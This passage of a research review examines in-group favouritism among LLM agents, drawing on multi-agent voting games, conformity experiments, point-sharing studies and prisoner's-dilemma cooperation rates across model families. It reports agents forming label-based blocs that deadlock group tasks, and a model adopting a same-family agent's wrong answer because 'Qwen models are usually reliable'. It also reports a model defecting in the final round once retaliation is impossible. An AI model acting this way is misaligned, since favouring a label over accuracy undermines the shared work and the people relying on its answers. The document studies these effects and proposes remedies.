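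An agent that pays attention to family names could be using accurate information about how other agents behave. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, by Affonso (2026), tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, including several prisoner's dilemmas. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Knowing a model's developer helped predict its cooperation more than knowing its size, generation or reasoning ability did.

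Models also differed in how they responded to a partner. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner defected. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.1% and 1.0% of the time, respectively. If these rates are used as *p* and *q*, the gap is 0.88 for Opus and 0.01 for Nano. By the earlier threshold of 1/3, an agent should cooperate with Opus but not with Nano, so it benefits from knowing which model its partner runs on.

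The family name is a much cruder guide than the model name to how often an agent will cooperate. Anthropic's four larger models cooperated 69% to 71.5% of the time, but its two small Haiku models only about 40%. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%. Cooperation rates also changed between generations. Among OpenAI's small models, they fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models they rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. If a manufacturer upgrades its agent from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, which cooperated 6.3% of the time, its partners' records of the agent's behavior will be wrong even though the family name is the same.

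Even an accurate average can obscure important differences between rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 56% of choices overall, but never in the tenth and final round, when its partner could no longer retaliate.

These differences can make agents look as if they favour their own family when they don't. Suppose A agents start by cooperating and then copy their partner's last move, while B agents always defect. Nobody sees a family name. Over ten rounds, they would cooperate at these rates:

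| | Partner from family A | Partner from family B |
|---|---|---|
| **A agent** | 100% | 10% |
| **B agent** | 0% | 0% |

Cooperation averages 50% within families and 5% between them. The A agents treat B agents badly only because B agents treat them badly, though the averages make the A agents seem to discriminate sharply. Affonso found the same tendency in real models, where cooperative models cooperated less when they met uncooperative ones.

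Comparing how both families treat the same partner, as Awuni and colleagues did with judges, does not fully solve the problem. A partners receive 100% cooperation from A agents and 0% from B agents, while B partners receive 0% from B agents and 10% from A agents. The differences between own-family and other-family treatment are 100 and −10 points, so the average still suggests a 45-point preference for one's own family. In the first round, before anyone can reciprocate, the differences are 100 points for A partners and −100 for B partners, which correctly average zero. An experimenter can also swap the family names without changing the models, so that any change in first-round cooperation must come from the names.

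### Do other lineages look alike?

Human outgroup homogeneity has a loose parallel in how language models describe people. For *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (2024), Lee, Montgomery and Lai had ChatGPT write about Americans of different ethnic groups and measured how similar the texts about each group were to one another. Texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were more alike than those about White Americans, and texts about women were slightly more alike than those about men.

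ChatGPT belongs to none of these groups, so this is not outgroup homogeneity in the relevant sense. The model may have learned from human writing that describes some groups with more variety than others. The pattern is also fragile. Lee and Lai (2024), in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, suspected that the software used to compare the texts might have introduced some of the bias, so they instead asked GPT-4 for single words or short phrases and counted how often its answers differed. With this method, which groups looked more uniform depended heavily on the topic and on small changes in the prompt.

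No published study seems to test whether a model tells agents of its own family apart better than agents of another. Bai and colleagues come closest, with a few examples of models' reasoning. Claude grouped GLM, Qwen and Kimi, which come from three different companies, as "Chinese models" that might write slightly differently. That resembles outgroup homogeneity, but GLM also reasoned about what "a Chinese AI model" would write. GLM called itself Claude half the time when asked who it was, so it is hard to say which group it would have counted as its own.

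A fair test would have to allow for related models writing alike. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), a classifier identified which of eight model families had written a text with about 82% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Its accuracy was only about 62% when it had to distinguish Llama-3.1-8B from a related model. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) used the models' own probabilities to identify which model wrote a text, and its errors were concentrated between Llama 2 and Llama 3. An unbiased A agent should therefore confuse B agents with one another, and A agents with one another too.

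Unequal exposure could still produce a bias, as it apparently did in the face-recognition network that Wang and colleagues tested. A language model that has seen more text from its own family might similarly pick up finer differences within that family. GPT-4 could tell itself from GPT-3.5 no worse than from Llama 2, but this is at most a weak hint of such a bias, because it doesn't show how well GPT-4 can tell other models apart.

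Montrey and Shultz's model depends on how agents assign blame, so an experiment on trading would be more informative than one on writing. One partner would ship old stock, and the experimenter would measure how much less the agent then cooperated with that partner's relatives. If the drop were larger for family B than for family A, even when behaviour varied equally within both families, the agent would be treating outsiders as more alike. An agent that failed every authorship test could still keep a separate record for each partner, because trading platforms normally give every partner an account name.

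## Does a family label alone make AI agents side with each other?

AI agents that can see one another's model families tend to side with agents labeled as their own family, even when the labels are false. The most direct evidence comes from *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), in which groups of agents made joint decisions with varying information about each other's families. Siding here means voting alike, which requires no sacrifice from an agent.

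### Two games with no reward for taking sides

Each group had 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five model families. The families were Google's Gemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Nvidia's Nemotron, Alibaba's Qwen and, in the largest groups only, the Chinese family GLM. All five are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

In Leader Election, every agent votes for a leader in each round and may vote for itself. The group succeeds when one candidate gets at least 75% of the votes. In Exclusion, every agent names another agent to remove, and an agent leaves if about two-thirds of the group names it. The group succeeds once it shrinks to the starting size of its smallest family. In both games, all the agents succeed or fail together, and no agent earns a reward for electing or keeping a member of its own family.

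Each round, an agent also sends its vote and a short message to two others of its choice. Most games ended after 20 rounds if the group had not succeeded by then.

Del Giudice and colleagues ran each setting 50 times. Without labels, the prompt listed the other agents as "agent_0", "agent_1" and so on. With true labels, the prompt also gave every agent's family and told the agent its own. With shuffled labels, each agent was told a false family, and the others saw the same one beside its name. In further runs, colours such as teal and coral replaced the family names.

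### How to measure a split

Del Giudice and colleagues tracked who sided with whom by turning each game into an agreement graph, a network with an arrow from each agent to every agent it messaged. If agent 1 tells agent 2 how it voted in four rounds, and agent 2 votes the same way in the following round three of those four times, the arrow from agent 1 to agent 2 has a strength of 3/4.

A standard algorithm then grouped agents that often matched each other's votes into clusters. The alignment score compares these clusters with the families. It is about 0 if the two groupings overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 if they are identical. A second measure divides the average strength of arrows between agents with the same label by the average for agents with different labels. Del Giudice and colleagues counted a setting as split only if both measures were reliably above chance.

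The second measure partly reflects whom agents choose to message, because a pair that never communicates counts as zero. Suppose 12 agents belong to four families of three, and an agent that receives a message matches the sender's vote half the time. If each agent messages both of its relatives but only three of the nine outsiders, the average strength is 1/2 within families and 1/6 between them. The ratio is 3, even though agents follow messages from relatives and outsiders equally often. The actual ratio in Exclusion games of this size, with true labels, was 2.98. Some or all of the split could therefore arise because agents message relatives more often, even if they don't trust them more.

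A group with a low alignment score may still have split along lines unrelated to family. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues simulated agents that learn to trust those who agree with them (*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). Two opposing camps could form even when no agent favoured its own label. Whether the camps followed the labels depended on how strongly agents favoured their own label and how many did so.

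### The groups followed the label, not the lineage

In all 24 settings with true or shuffled family labels, agents split along the labels they could see. They did not split along family lines in any of the 12 settings without labels. The table gives the range of alignment scores across the six settings of each game.

| Labels shown | Clusters compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
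| **None** | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| **True families** | True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| **Shuffled families** | Labels shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| **Shuffled families** | True families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |
| **Shuffled colours** | Colours shown | 0.18–0.31 | 0.72–0.95 |

When the labels were shuffled, the clusters matched the true families in only two settings, both with families of four, three and two agents. At those sizes, any shuffle that gives every agent a false label must give all the members of one of the smaller families the same label. The labels and the true families therefore overlap, so a split by label looks partly like a split by family.

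The colours are the cleanest test because they have no reputation. When Del Giudice and colleagues shuffled them, each colour covered at least two families and each family had at least two colours. The groups still split by colour, and in Exclusion the split was sharper than with shuffled family names. An arbitrary category was enough to divide the agents, as it was for the boys whom Tajfel and his colleagues sorted into Klee and Kandinsky groups.

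Lineage might still strengthen a split when the label is true, but any such effect is inconsistent. In Leader Election, true family names produced higher alignment scores than shuffled ones in all six settings. In Exclusion, however, scores in groups of 9 and 12 were lower when each colour matched a real family.

Agents mostly accepted the labels they received. With no label, they correctly named their own family in only 35% of answers. With a false label, they repeated it 78% of the time and named their true family 11% of the time. In one game, a Qwen agent labeled GPT argued that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence". Similarly, Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o preferred whichever company's name appeared in its prompt.

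When Del Giudice and colleagues removed Gemma, groups still split along the visible labels, though less sharply, so the result does not depend on one family. With true labels, alignment scores fell to between 0.22 and 0.27 in Leader Election and between 0.40 and 0.54 in Exclusion.

### What the split cost

Groups with visible labels took longer to decide and failed more often. Each pair of figures in the table gives the average without labels, then the average with true labels. Token counts include the agents' reasoning and messages.

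| Task | Agents | Success | Rounds | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader Election** | 9 | 100% → 96% | 6.9 → 9.8 | 91 → 161 |
| | 12 | 99% → 86% | 7.2 → 10.5 | 114 → 208 |
| | 25 | 99% → 84% | 7.9 → 10.9 | 216 → 403 |
| **Exclusion** | 9 | 100% → 89% | 12.0 → 13.9 | 166 → 227 |
| | 12 | 83% → 50% | 17.3 → 18.8 | 219 → 295 |
| | 25 | 8% → 0% | 29.9 → 30.0 | 623 → 711 |
| **Science questions** | 9 | 82% → 75% | 8.4 → 11.0 | 316 → 346 |
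| | 12 | 72% → 64% | 12.6 → 14.5 | 395 → 430 |

Labels reduced the success rate across the two games from 96% to 81%, leaving out the 25-agent version of Exclusion, which almost no group completed. Groups with labels also used about 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens.

The voting rules help explain why blocs were so damaging. Nine agents need seven votes to elect a leader. If they come from three families of three, even two united families have only six votes, so a candidate needs votes from all three. An agent that holds out for a leader from its own family can easily cause a deadlock.

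The science questions came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice problems. The group elected an agent whose answer became the group's answer, so agents now had a good reason to prefer some candidates to others. The groups still split along visible labels, with alignment scores of 0.28 to 0.40 for true families.

One game shows how this can lead to a wrong answer. A Qwen agent had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent with a wrong one because "Qwen models are usually reliable". In the next round, it received the same wrong answer from both Qwen agents it had contacted, and adopted it. The group elected the first of those two agents and got the question wrong. A single game can't show how often this happens, but the drop in success rates suggests such mistakes are not rare.

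The split harmed the agents' shared task and gave no family an advantage, so it was favouritism without collusion, like the collapse of cooperation between the manufacturers' families.

### Do agents respond to the label or to familiar writing?

Related models write alike, so agents might have sided with relatives because their messages seemed familiar. To test this, Del Giudice and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to other agents' messages. Models assigned slightly higher probability to messages from their true family, but the gap was at most 0.07 nats (units of log-probability) per character, which makes each character about 7% more probable.

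Even a gap of 0.07 per character makes a 100-character message about 1,100 times as probable. The models' probabilities may therefore contain plenty of information about lineage, as the authorship studies also suggest.

The style gap didn't change with the labels, which is a better reason to doubt that style caused the split. The gap was present in the unlabelled games, even though groups did not split by family there. When the labels were shuffled, groups split by the false labels, but the style gap still followed the true families.

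The researchers also calculated the probability that each agent would cast the same vote as each of the others, given the prompt it had just before voting, which included the messages it had received. The adoption gap is the difference in this probability between agents with the same label and agents with different labels. On average, it was small without labels and larger with them. When the labels were shuffled, the gap followed the shuffled labels.

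For GPT-OSS agents playing Leader Election in evenly divided groups of 12, the gap was 0.10 nats per token without labels and 0.23 with true labels. A gap of 0.23 means each token of a vote is about 26% more probable. When the labels were shuffled, the gap was 0.16 for agents that shared a label and 0.06 for agents that shared a true family.

The pattern does not hold for every model. In Exclusion, GPT-OSS agents with true labels had a gap of −0.07 in evenly divided groups and almost zero in the others. Gemma agents had gaps of 0.15 and 0.23 in the same game even without labels, perhaps because copies of the same model often vote alike without knowing they are related.

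The adoption gap also does not prove that agents trust their own group more. An agent that hears mainly from others with its label knows more about which candidates they support and may vote with them for that reason. Two agents may also choose the same candidate independently.

### Loyalty or a convenient way to coordinate?

Both games require agents to agree on one of many candidates that, apart from their labels, differ only in number. In such situations people often settle on whatever stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. A label could be a focal point too. An agent labeled Qwen might support another "Qwen" because it expects the others with that label to do so, without caring which family wins.

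Some of the messages fit this explanation. In one game, an agent labelled Gemma urged others to unite behind a GPT candidate so the group could reach a decision. In another, an agent labelled Gemma proposed removing a GPT agent because this would leave GPT with two members and the other families with three. These agents seem to have used families to count votes and plan majorities. Words such as "team" and "count" were more common with shuffled labels than with true ones.

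The games' design may have encouraged agents to think about families. In the Leader Election prompt, agents are asked who should "represent the group" and told that the leader will be its only channel of communication with humans. An agent could take this as a reason to seek representation for its own family. In an evenly divided Exclusion game, exactly enough places remain for one family, so keeping a whole family is an obvious way to finish. This might explain why groups split more sharply in Exclusion.

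This explanation is still possible even though the labels made coordination worse for the group as a whole, because a label can help three agents agree with each other while making it harder for twelve to agree. A better test would give agents another easy way to converge, such as a rule that ties go to the agent with the lowest number. If the split then disappeared, coordination would probably explain it. If agents still held out for candidates with their own label, they would seem to favour the label for its own sake.

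The games also cannot fully separate the effect of a label from the effect of history, because the alignment scores cover whole games, during which agents could respond to how others had voted. The unlabelled games don't solve this problem, because hiding labels would also remove favouritism of the kind in Montrey and Shultz's model. But at least one agent considered working with others that shared its label in the first round, before any of them had done anything.

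### Following a majority that is wrong

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) removed both history and the need to coordinate. It tested 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on nine sets of questions. Each model first answered each question alone. If it answered correctly, it saw the question again in a fresh conversation, along with the same wrong answer from seven supposed participants. Conformity is the share of these questions on which the model switched to the majority's answer.

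The other participants were not real agents, and their contributions were single letters, so the model could not respond to a familiar style. In some trials, the prompt assigned the model to a group and labelled the other participants as members of that group or another.

| Groups | Wrong majority from own group | Wrong majority from other group |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue and green** | 16.4% | 4.2% |
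| **AI and human** | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| **Own model family and GPT** | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| **Average** | 16.7% | 7.6% |

Without any groups, models conformed 13.3% of the time. On average, sharing a group with the majority raised conformity by 3.5 percentage points, and belonging to a different group lowered it by 5.6. Soffer and colleagues compare this with an experiment by Abrams and colleagues (1990), in which people's conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority came from their own group and fell to 8% when it came from another. The models' conformity shifted in the same directions, but by much less.

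Labelling the majority as members of the model's own family raised conformity by 3.1 points over the unlabelled baseline, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.086). Ten of the 12 models conformed more, but Llama-3.2-3B pulled the average down. It conformed 40.8% of the time without labels, compared with at most 16.9% for any other model, and any label made it conform less. Without it, the increase is 4.4 points and significant (*p* = 0.002). Soffer and colleagues report both figures, but removing a model after seeing the results is a weak basis for a conclusion.

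Comparing the two kinds of majority directly avoids this problem. Models followed a wrong majority from their own family 9.5 points more often than one from the GPT family, a highly significant difference with all 12 models included. About two-thirds of this difference comes from models following GPT majorities less often than unlabelled ones. Models may therefore discount outsiders more than they favour insiders, but the baseline is uncertain because they may have taken the unlabelled participants for humans.

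The other family was always GPT, so the models could have distrusted GPT in particular. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because colours had an even larger effect. Soffer and colleagues also never gave a model a false family name, so unlike Del Giudice and colleagues, they can't show that a false name has the same effect as a true one.

A participant who gave the right answer sometimes made the model more likely to conform to the wrong one. When six participants from the model's own family gave the wrong answer and one GPT participant gave the right one, conformity rose from 16.4% to 21.6%. When the majority was GPT and the lone dissenter came from the model's own family, conformity fell from 6.9% to 3.2%. The labels may be more prominent when both groups are present. In the manufacturers' market, a B agent that corrected a mistake shared by several A agents might make an A agent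 more confident in the mistake.

Labels that imply something about quality can outweigh group membership. Soffer and colleagues told some models that they lacked a safety credential, such as an external audit, and labeled the other participants as either having or lacking one. These models followed a wrong majority 18.9% of the time when it had the credential and 11.8% of the time when it also lacked one. They followed the other group more often because its label suggested that it was more reliable.

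### Does reasoning remove the effect?

When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step before answering, conformity to an unlabelled majority fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. The average effects of belonging to the same group or a different one were no longer statistically significant relative to that baseline. The researchers conclude that reasoning suppresses most of the group effects.

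Their direct comparison supports a weaker conclusion for model families. Even with reasoning, models followed a wrong majority from their own family 8.1% of the time and a GPT majority 4.7% of the time. The difference of about 3.3 points is roughly a third of the difference without reasoning, but still significant.

The agents in the voting games often reasoned at length, sometimes for more than 10,000 characters in a single round, and still split along their labels. Reasoning may help more when a question has a right answer that a model can work out for itself. An agent choosing between equally suitable leaders has no such answer to find, and may use its reasoning to plan a coalition.

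### When the other agent seems similar

Agents may also follow others that resemble them, even without a shared label. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B to play characters, such as a 35-year-old software engineer. Each model saw two different wrong answers to a question, one from a character more similar to its own and one from a less similar character. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o adopted the more similar character's answer more often, by 4 percentage points when the gap in similarity was small and by 21 points when it was largest.

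The preference sometimes disappeared or reversed when the gap in similarity was small. In one comparison on the same questions, Qwen3-8B preferred the less similar character's answer by 2.7 points. When only one character gave an answer, models adopted the same wrong answer 2 to 12 points more often from a similar character than from a dissimilar one, depending on the model and questions.

This experiment tests similarity to oneself, not how alike outsiders seem, and the similarity is between the characters the models play rather than the models themselves. A model playing an engineer may also be imitating how it thinks an engineer would react to an artist. The results make it more plausible that similarity affects whom an agent believes, but they provide little evidence about model families.

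### From agreeing to cooperating

An agent gives up nothing when it votes for a relative or repeats that relative's answer, but it does give something up when it ships sound parts. An A agent might believe what another A agent tells it and still send it old stock. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) notes that the agent making the choice gave up nothing in the paper's original task, or in any published minimal-group study of language models its authors could find.

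Both experiments are also limited by the models they used. Del Giudice and colleagues used models that mostly have 20 to 35 billion parameters, and Soffer and colleagues used models with 3 to 72 billion. The leading commercial models may behave differently. Without labels, Soffer and colleagues' four largest models conformed to a wrong majority about 7% of the time, compared with 28% for the two smallest. If larger models generally follow other agents less, labels may also affect them less, but neither experiment tested this on the strongest models.

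### Hiding the labels

The simplest remedy is not to show agents which family the others belong to. Del Giudice and colleagues suggest describing only the abilities that matter for the task, while the coordinating software records which model each agent uses so that operators can still trace errors and assign work to suitable models. In the unlabelled games that Del Giudice and colleagues checked, no agent reintroduced the labels by naming a model family in its messages. That may not hold elsewhere, as the buyer's agent in Project Deal showed.

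In Lei and colleagues' experiment, hiding information about characters also brought the preference for similar characters close to zero. When the characters had to remain visible, telling GPT-4o to judge answers only on their merits reduced the preference more than either of two more elaborate instructions did. Soffer and colleagues recommend having each agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's. This prevents labels from influencing the first answer, though they could still affect later discussion.

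Hiding names in trading removes information that can help agents predict behaviour, as Affonso's results show. Without names, an agent would have to learn from experience how each partner behaves. Giving each partner a separate, lasting identifier would make this possible and preserve direct reciprocity without encouraging agents to judge partners by family. The identifiers should not contain a shared tag, such as a team name or colour, because agents may form groups around that instead.

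## Does favouritism between AI agents survive when it costs something?

AI agents can still favour each other when doing so means giving something up, but the group label is then no longer the main cause. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Yujiao Chen had agents share out points and varied whether they could keep any for themselves. An arbitrary group name was enough to produce strong favouritism when agents couldn't keep points. When they could, the name mattered much less, and they chose mainly based on how they had seen others behave.

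### Ten points to share

Each society in Chen's main experiments has eight agents running on the same model, split into two groups with names like Blue and Gold. The names change at random from one society to the next, so they carry no meaning. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. By the end, each agent has a log of about thirty events showing what it gave and received and which group everyone belonged to.

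Every agent then makes a series of choices between an insider and an outsider, each in a new request to the model with no memory of the previous ones. Favouritism is the insider's points minus the outsider's. Chen measures the label effect by withholding the log and comparing choices with and without visible group names, and the history effect by keeping the names visible and comparing choices with and without the log.

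In the costless version of the task, the agent must give away all ten points and is told in the prompt that it will receive nothing either way. In the costly version, it can keep as many as it likes. Chen ran both versions on 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. The table shows selected results, in points.

| Model | Costless task, label effect | Costless task, history effect | Costly task, label effect | Costly task, history effect |
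|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1 Nano** | 1.55 | −1.26 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| **GPT-4.1 Mini** | 6.23 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 9.24 | 0.76 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 9.57 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 3.62 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5** | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

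### What changes when agents can keep points

Twelve of the OpenAI models had a label effect of more than 3 points when favouritism cost nothing. Their median effect fell from more than 6 points to about 2 once agents could keep some for themselves.

The costless prompt seems to encourage extreme choices. More than half of the splits under the original wording gave all ten points to one side. That share fell to 25% when Chen deleted only the sentence about receiving nothing, and to zero when agents could keep points.

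The label still clearly influenced who received points when agents could keep some for themselves. The drop in points exaggerates how much their preference weakened, because agents that keep points have fewer to give away. In the wording test, agents with the option to keep points kept about four, and the label effect was about 2.6. If they would have split the remaining six evenly without the label, the insider got about 4.3 points and the outsider 1.7, so the insider received 72% of the points given away. GPT-4.1 Mini's effect of 6.23 when agents couldn't keep points corresponds to about 81%.

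The history effect in the costly task was about 3.5 to 8 points for 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. It was usually smaller in the costless task, partly because the models already gave insiders most of the points based on the label alone. Favouritism grew with the number of rounds in the log, although GPT-5.6 Terra was close to its maximum after only two rounds.

Agents with a log were also more generous. Without one, they kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model. With one, all but two of the OpenAI models kept less than 3. Almost all of Terra's extra generosity went to insiders. Without a log, Terra gave away at most 6.6 points, so a label effect of 2.25 means the outsider received at most about 2.2. With a log, it gave the insider nearly all ten. The insider gained at least 5.5 points, while the outsider lost at most about 2.2. Balliet and colleagues found the same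 pattern in people, whereas in Montrey and Shultz's model cooperation with outsiders was lost.

The history effect extended to strangers. After the ten rounds, Chen introduced two newcomers, one from each group, who had not yet dealt with anyone. In 13 of the 15 models, the log made agents favour the newcomer from their own group. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the effect was 3.49 points, almost as large as with familiar partners.

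This resembles pooling, since the agents applied what they had learned about a group to strangers. But an agent that knows only a stranger's group has no other information to use, and by then the group names gave some information about how members behaved. The pooled-blame model requires an agent to hold the group's record against a partner even when the partner's own record is good.

### Do agents copy their group?

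Chen replaced the live rounds with scripted ones to find out what agents learned from the log. The table shows how many more points the insider received than the outsider after each of four scripts. A negative number means the agent favoured the outsider.

| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
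| **GPT-4.1 Nano** | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| **GPT-4.1 Mini** | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 | −1.6 |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5** | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

All 18 models favoured outsiders after seeing their own group do so, which is hard to explain by fixed group loyalty. When everyone in the log had split evenly, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points. In these tests the group names were hidden when agents chose, so they had to recognise the candidates from the log. An even history might therefore not remove the small effect of a visible label.

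Live tests can miss a model's tendency to favour its own group. GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 live replies and seemed to have no group bias. But after a scripted log in which each group favoured itself, it favoured the insider by 5.6 points. Favouritism was 5.0 points when the log contained only other agents' choices and 0.2 when it contained only Astra's own past choices, so Astra mostly copies others. Its live societies stayed fair because every agent was Astra and started with an even split, so there was no favouritism to copy. In a market where other models already favour their own groups, Astra might well do the same.

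Sonnet 5.5 behaved much like Astra, splitting evenly in live games but favouring its own group after seeing a log of favouritism. Opus 5.5 also split evenly in live games. It favoured outsiders by 3.2 points when its own group had done so, but favoured insiders by only 0.8 points after seeing each group favour itself.

Chen calls this conformity to observed behaviour. With familiar partners, direct reciprocity could explain much of it, because insiders have been more generous to the agent when each group favours itself and less generous when the agent's own group favours the other side. But reciprocity cannot explain why 13 of the OpenAI models favoured insiders by 4.5 to 8.2 points when the log contained only their own past gifts. Those models seem to continue whatever pattern is recorded as theirs in the log.

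The agents also did not seem attached to a particular group name. In another experiment, Chen moved agents into a different group and had them choose between a stranger from the old group and one from the new. On 14 of 15 models, they favoured the stranger from the new group.

### One partner's record against the group's

Whether pooled blame can spread among AI agents depends on how they treat an outsider who has behaved well but whose group has not. Chen's most important test of this uses a log in which each group generally favours itself, with two exceptions. One insider always gave the agent 0 to 2 points out of ten, and one outsider gave it 8 to 10. The agent then divides its own points between those two.

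Eleven of the OpenAI models went by the individual's record and gave 1.3 to 8.9 points more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest went by the group's record and gave 0.6 to 4.3 points more to the stingy insider.

For the eleven larger models, this is good evidence against the kind of pooling that Montrey and Shultz assume. An A agent running on one of them would probably keep shipping sound parts to an honest B agent even after other B agents had cheated. However, the outsider's record was unusually clear. An agent might judge a partner more by its group when the partner has a mixed record or has traded with the agent only once or twice.

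The four smallest models don't fit outgroup homogeneity either. An agent with that bias would have little reason to prefer either candidate, because it would recognise the insider as stingy and expect little from the outsider, whose group had mostly been stingy. The small models instead gave the insider credit for its group's generosity, so they seem to have judged both candidates by their groups. If agents judge insiders as well as outsiders by their groups, blame can spread within a group as easily as between groups.

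Outgroup homogeneity predicts a result near zero, and Claude Haiku 4.5 came close at −0.2. When Chen made the group names visible during the choice, GPT-4.1 moved from −1.6 to +0.5 and GPT-4o from −1.3 to +1.4. But an agent could produce the same numbers by giving some weight to the individual's record and some to the group's, for insiders and outsiders alike. An experimenter could separate the explanations by measuring how much more a generous member receives than a stingy member of the same group. Under outgroup homogeneity, this difference would be larger among insiders than among outsiders.

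Seeing family names made the agents rely more on a partner's group, even though they had the same information about each partner whether or not the names were visible. Whatever the cause, hiding the names could help a mid-sized model judge its partners individually.

Models do judge individuals by their group when they have no individual record to use. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), models filled 40 jobs with applicants from four fictional groups. The applicants were new each time, all had a 90% chance of success, and the model earned a point for each successful hire. The models soon began steering each group towards particular kinds of work. This sorting was scored from 0, where every group is spread evenly over four kinds of job, to 2, where each group does only one kind. Random hiring scored 0.25, people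 scored 0.84 and the leading models averaged 1.39. Newer and larger models sorted the groups more strictly than their predecessors.

The models in the hiring game were told only each applicant's group, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that stronger models rely less on groups. In a similar task about resettling refugees, Wu and colleagues added each person's age and education, and most models sorted less by group. Capable models may judge by group mainly when they have little other information. The hiring game also doesn't show outgroup homogeneity, because the model belonged to none of the groups. Sorting by group didn't hurt the model's results either, since every applicant was equally likely to succeed.

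### Who pays for one member's offence?

Chen also scripted a scandal in which a member of the agent's own group was caught cheating. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, the cheat's points fell to zero. Agents' favouritism towards uninvolved members changed by less than a point on 14 models, so agents directed their punishment almost entirely at the offender.

This is weaker evidence against pooled blame than it may seem, because the cheat was an insider. Montrey and Shultz's agents keep separate records for insiders, so they too would punish only the cheat. A decisive test would have an outsider cheat and then measure how the agent treats other outsiders. Chen did script cheating by an outsider and found that some models punished an outsider more harshly than an insider, by 1 to 4.3 points, but gives no figures for how they treated the rest of the outsider's group.

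Blame did spread within the agent's own group after a more personal offence. In this script, two insiders targeted the agent for five rounds while the rest of the group went along. On 12 of 15 models, the agent then gave much less to the insiders who had not taken part, mostly keeping the points for itself instead of giving them to outsiders. These bystanders were not entirely innocent, since they had tolerated the mistreatment, but the result is still the opposite of what outgroup homogeneity predicts for insiders.

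Favouritism largely recovered when the group's other members publicly reprimanded the offenders. Fifteen rounds after the mistreatment ended, Terra favoured its own group by 9.3 points if the others had reprimanded the offenders, compared with 6.1 if the offenders had apologised and 2.3 if nobody had done anything. The stronger models still gave the offenders themselves almost nothing. Agents can apparently stop blaming a group when its other members distance themselves from the offence, which Montrey and Shultz's agents have no way to do.

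When the other group excluded and robbed the agent's group for five rounds, favouritism did not change consistently, rising by 2.4 points on GPT-4o and falling by 2.0 on GPT-5.1. It should have risen if agents blamed every outsider for what some had done, although several models already gave almost everything to insiders and had little room to favour them more. The script also attributed the mistreatment to the whole group, so the experiment could not test whether agents would blame an innocent outsider.

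### Five hundred turns

Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, studied larger groups over more turns. Each simulation had 20 agents running on the same model, split evenly into two groups called Kappa and Tilon. The six models tested had 7 to 12 billion parameters. In each of 500 turns, one agent met a random partner and chose an action, such as complimenting, cooperating, staying neutral or criticising. Fixed rules converted the actions into trust scores, which started at 0.5 and could range from 0 to 1. A compliment, for example, raised each agent's trust in the other by 0.15. Before choosing an action, each agent saw its own trust scores for all the other agents.

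When Lee hid the partners' labels, trust in insiders and outsiders differed by less than 0.01 on average in every model. When the labels were visible, agents ended up trusting insiders more, with gaps ranging from 0.014 for OLMo to 0.100 for Qwen3.

History alone cannot explain this gap. Agents with hidden labels had just as long a history, and their trust scores also influenced their later choices, but because they could not see the labels, the good relationships they developed did not follow group lines.

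The label could explain the gap even if agents learned very little from earlier meetings. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so an average pair met only about 2.6 times in 500 turns. With visible labels, a meeting between two Qwen3 insiders raised trust by 0.054 more than a meeting between an insider and an outsider. Over 2.6 meetings, that adds up to 0.14, which is more than the observed gap. A small, constant bias towards insiders could therefore have produced the gap. However, 0.054 is an average over the whole simulation, so earlier meetings may have increased the bias in later turns.

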